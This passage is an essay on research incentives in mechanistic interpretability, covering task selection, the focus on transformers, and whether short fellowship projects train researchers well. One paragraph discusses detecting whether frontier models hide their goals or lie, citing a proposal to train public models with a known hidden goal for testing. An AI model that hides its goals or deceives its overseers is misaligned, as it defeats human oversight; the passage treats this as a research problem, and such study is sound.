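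**Tasks that are hard to define.** The review uses the phrase "Streetlight Interpretability" for the habit of choosing tasks because they are easy to analyze, after an old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. The sentence about Mary and John has one correct ending, and changing one name produces a useful comparison. A researcher studying how a model judges that a business plan is unconvincing would have no single correct word to look for and no obvious change to make.

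The choice of tasks makes the methods look better than they are. Even on simple tasks, a circuit can match the model on average but not in individual cases. If a model scores 5 on one sentence and 1 on another, a circuit that scores 3 on both has the right average but is off by 2 each time.

Career pressure is a plausible cause here, because a well-chosen task makes a publishable circuit much more likely while requiring the same models and computing power. Such a task fits Fujimura's idea of a doable problem. But people with secure jobs face the same technical obstacle. According to the review, which cites work by Nanda and colleagues as an example, attempts to find circuits for arbitrary tasks have gone less well. Starting with tasks where researchers can check the answer also makes good scientific sense, as long as they don't assume that other tasks will be equally easy.

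**Other kinds of network.** The review says that the vast majority of mechanistic research covers one family of image networks and two families of text models, those based on BERT and GPT. Researchers have done much less work on diffusion models, which generate images, and state space models, which process text by updating a running summary instead of looking back at every earlier word. Comparing them with transformers would help test *Zoom In*'s claim that different networks develop similar features and circuits.

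Career rewards should encourage research on networks other than transformers, since applying a known method to a new kind of network is close to the safe project described above. The neglect of this research is therefore evidence against the idea that newcomers simply take whatever will yield a paper. More likely, people who worry about leading language models have reasoned that transformers are more important to study, because most of those models are transformers. Packages such as TransformerLens reinforce this choice by making transformers the easiest networks to work with. The focus on transformers would look shortsighted if companies switched to a different design.

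Lack of access matters more for questions about the newest models, such as whether they hide their goals. Outsiders often can't inspect these models, and they couldn't easily check a lie detector without knowing when the model was lying. Nanda recommends training public models to have a known hidden goal or false belief, then testing methods on them. This makes the question suitable for a short fellowship, though a method that works on an artificial example may fail on a model that learned to deceive on its own.

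### Are short projects good training?

Nanda's guide, which is mainly about learning rather than careers, makes a good case for starting with small, checkable projects. He divides research skills by how quickly people get feedback on them. Someone can find out within hours whether an experiment worked, but it may take months or years to learn whether a question was worth asking. He therefore recommends a few weeks of projects lasting one to five days each, then larger ones in one- or two-week sprints. Until beginners develop good judgment, they can take a question from a mentor or extend an existing paper.

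A beginner who spends three months on a hard question and fails usually can't tell whether the question, the method or the code was at fault. Nanda warns that beginners also tend to become confident in their ideas before they can recognize bad ones. It seems reasonable for a training program to protect them from these problems. Students in the phage course also learned to count plaques before they were expected to make discoveries.

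Nanda advises beginners not to worry about public output at first, and says that a well-analyzed negative result is much better than a poorly supported positive one. Kantamneni and Engels's paper on autoencoders reported a well-analyzed negative result and attracted a lot of attention, so the field has rewarded such work at least once. It helped that many people already cared about autoencoders. A negative result on a little-known question would probably get less credit.

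Short projects are less suited to teaching people to check their work thoroughly. The review says that interpretability researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, and that validation takes a lot of time and effort. A fellow in the ninth week of ten has little to gain personally from another test, because it might undermine the main result when there is no time left to replace it. A mentor can insist on the test, but it would use up scarce time at the end of the program.

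The training argument also covers only the first months. Nanda suggests that researchers drop a project by default at the end of each sprint unless it looks very promising. This rule is sensible for beginners, but a researcher who follows it for years will rarely finish anything that takes longer than two weeks to look promising. Researchers again face pressure to publish whenever they apply for a doctorate, a grant or a job, so a fellow who planned to take on a harder question later may keep postponing it.

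Stoeger and colleagues recommend stable, long-term support for scientists who work on the unknown, because grants merely labeled as exploratory had not changed what people studied. In interpretability, the closest equivalent is a permanent research job, but newcomers usually need published work to get one.
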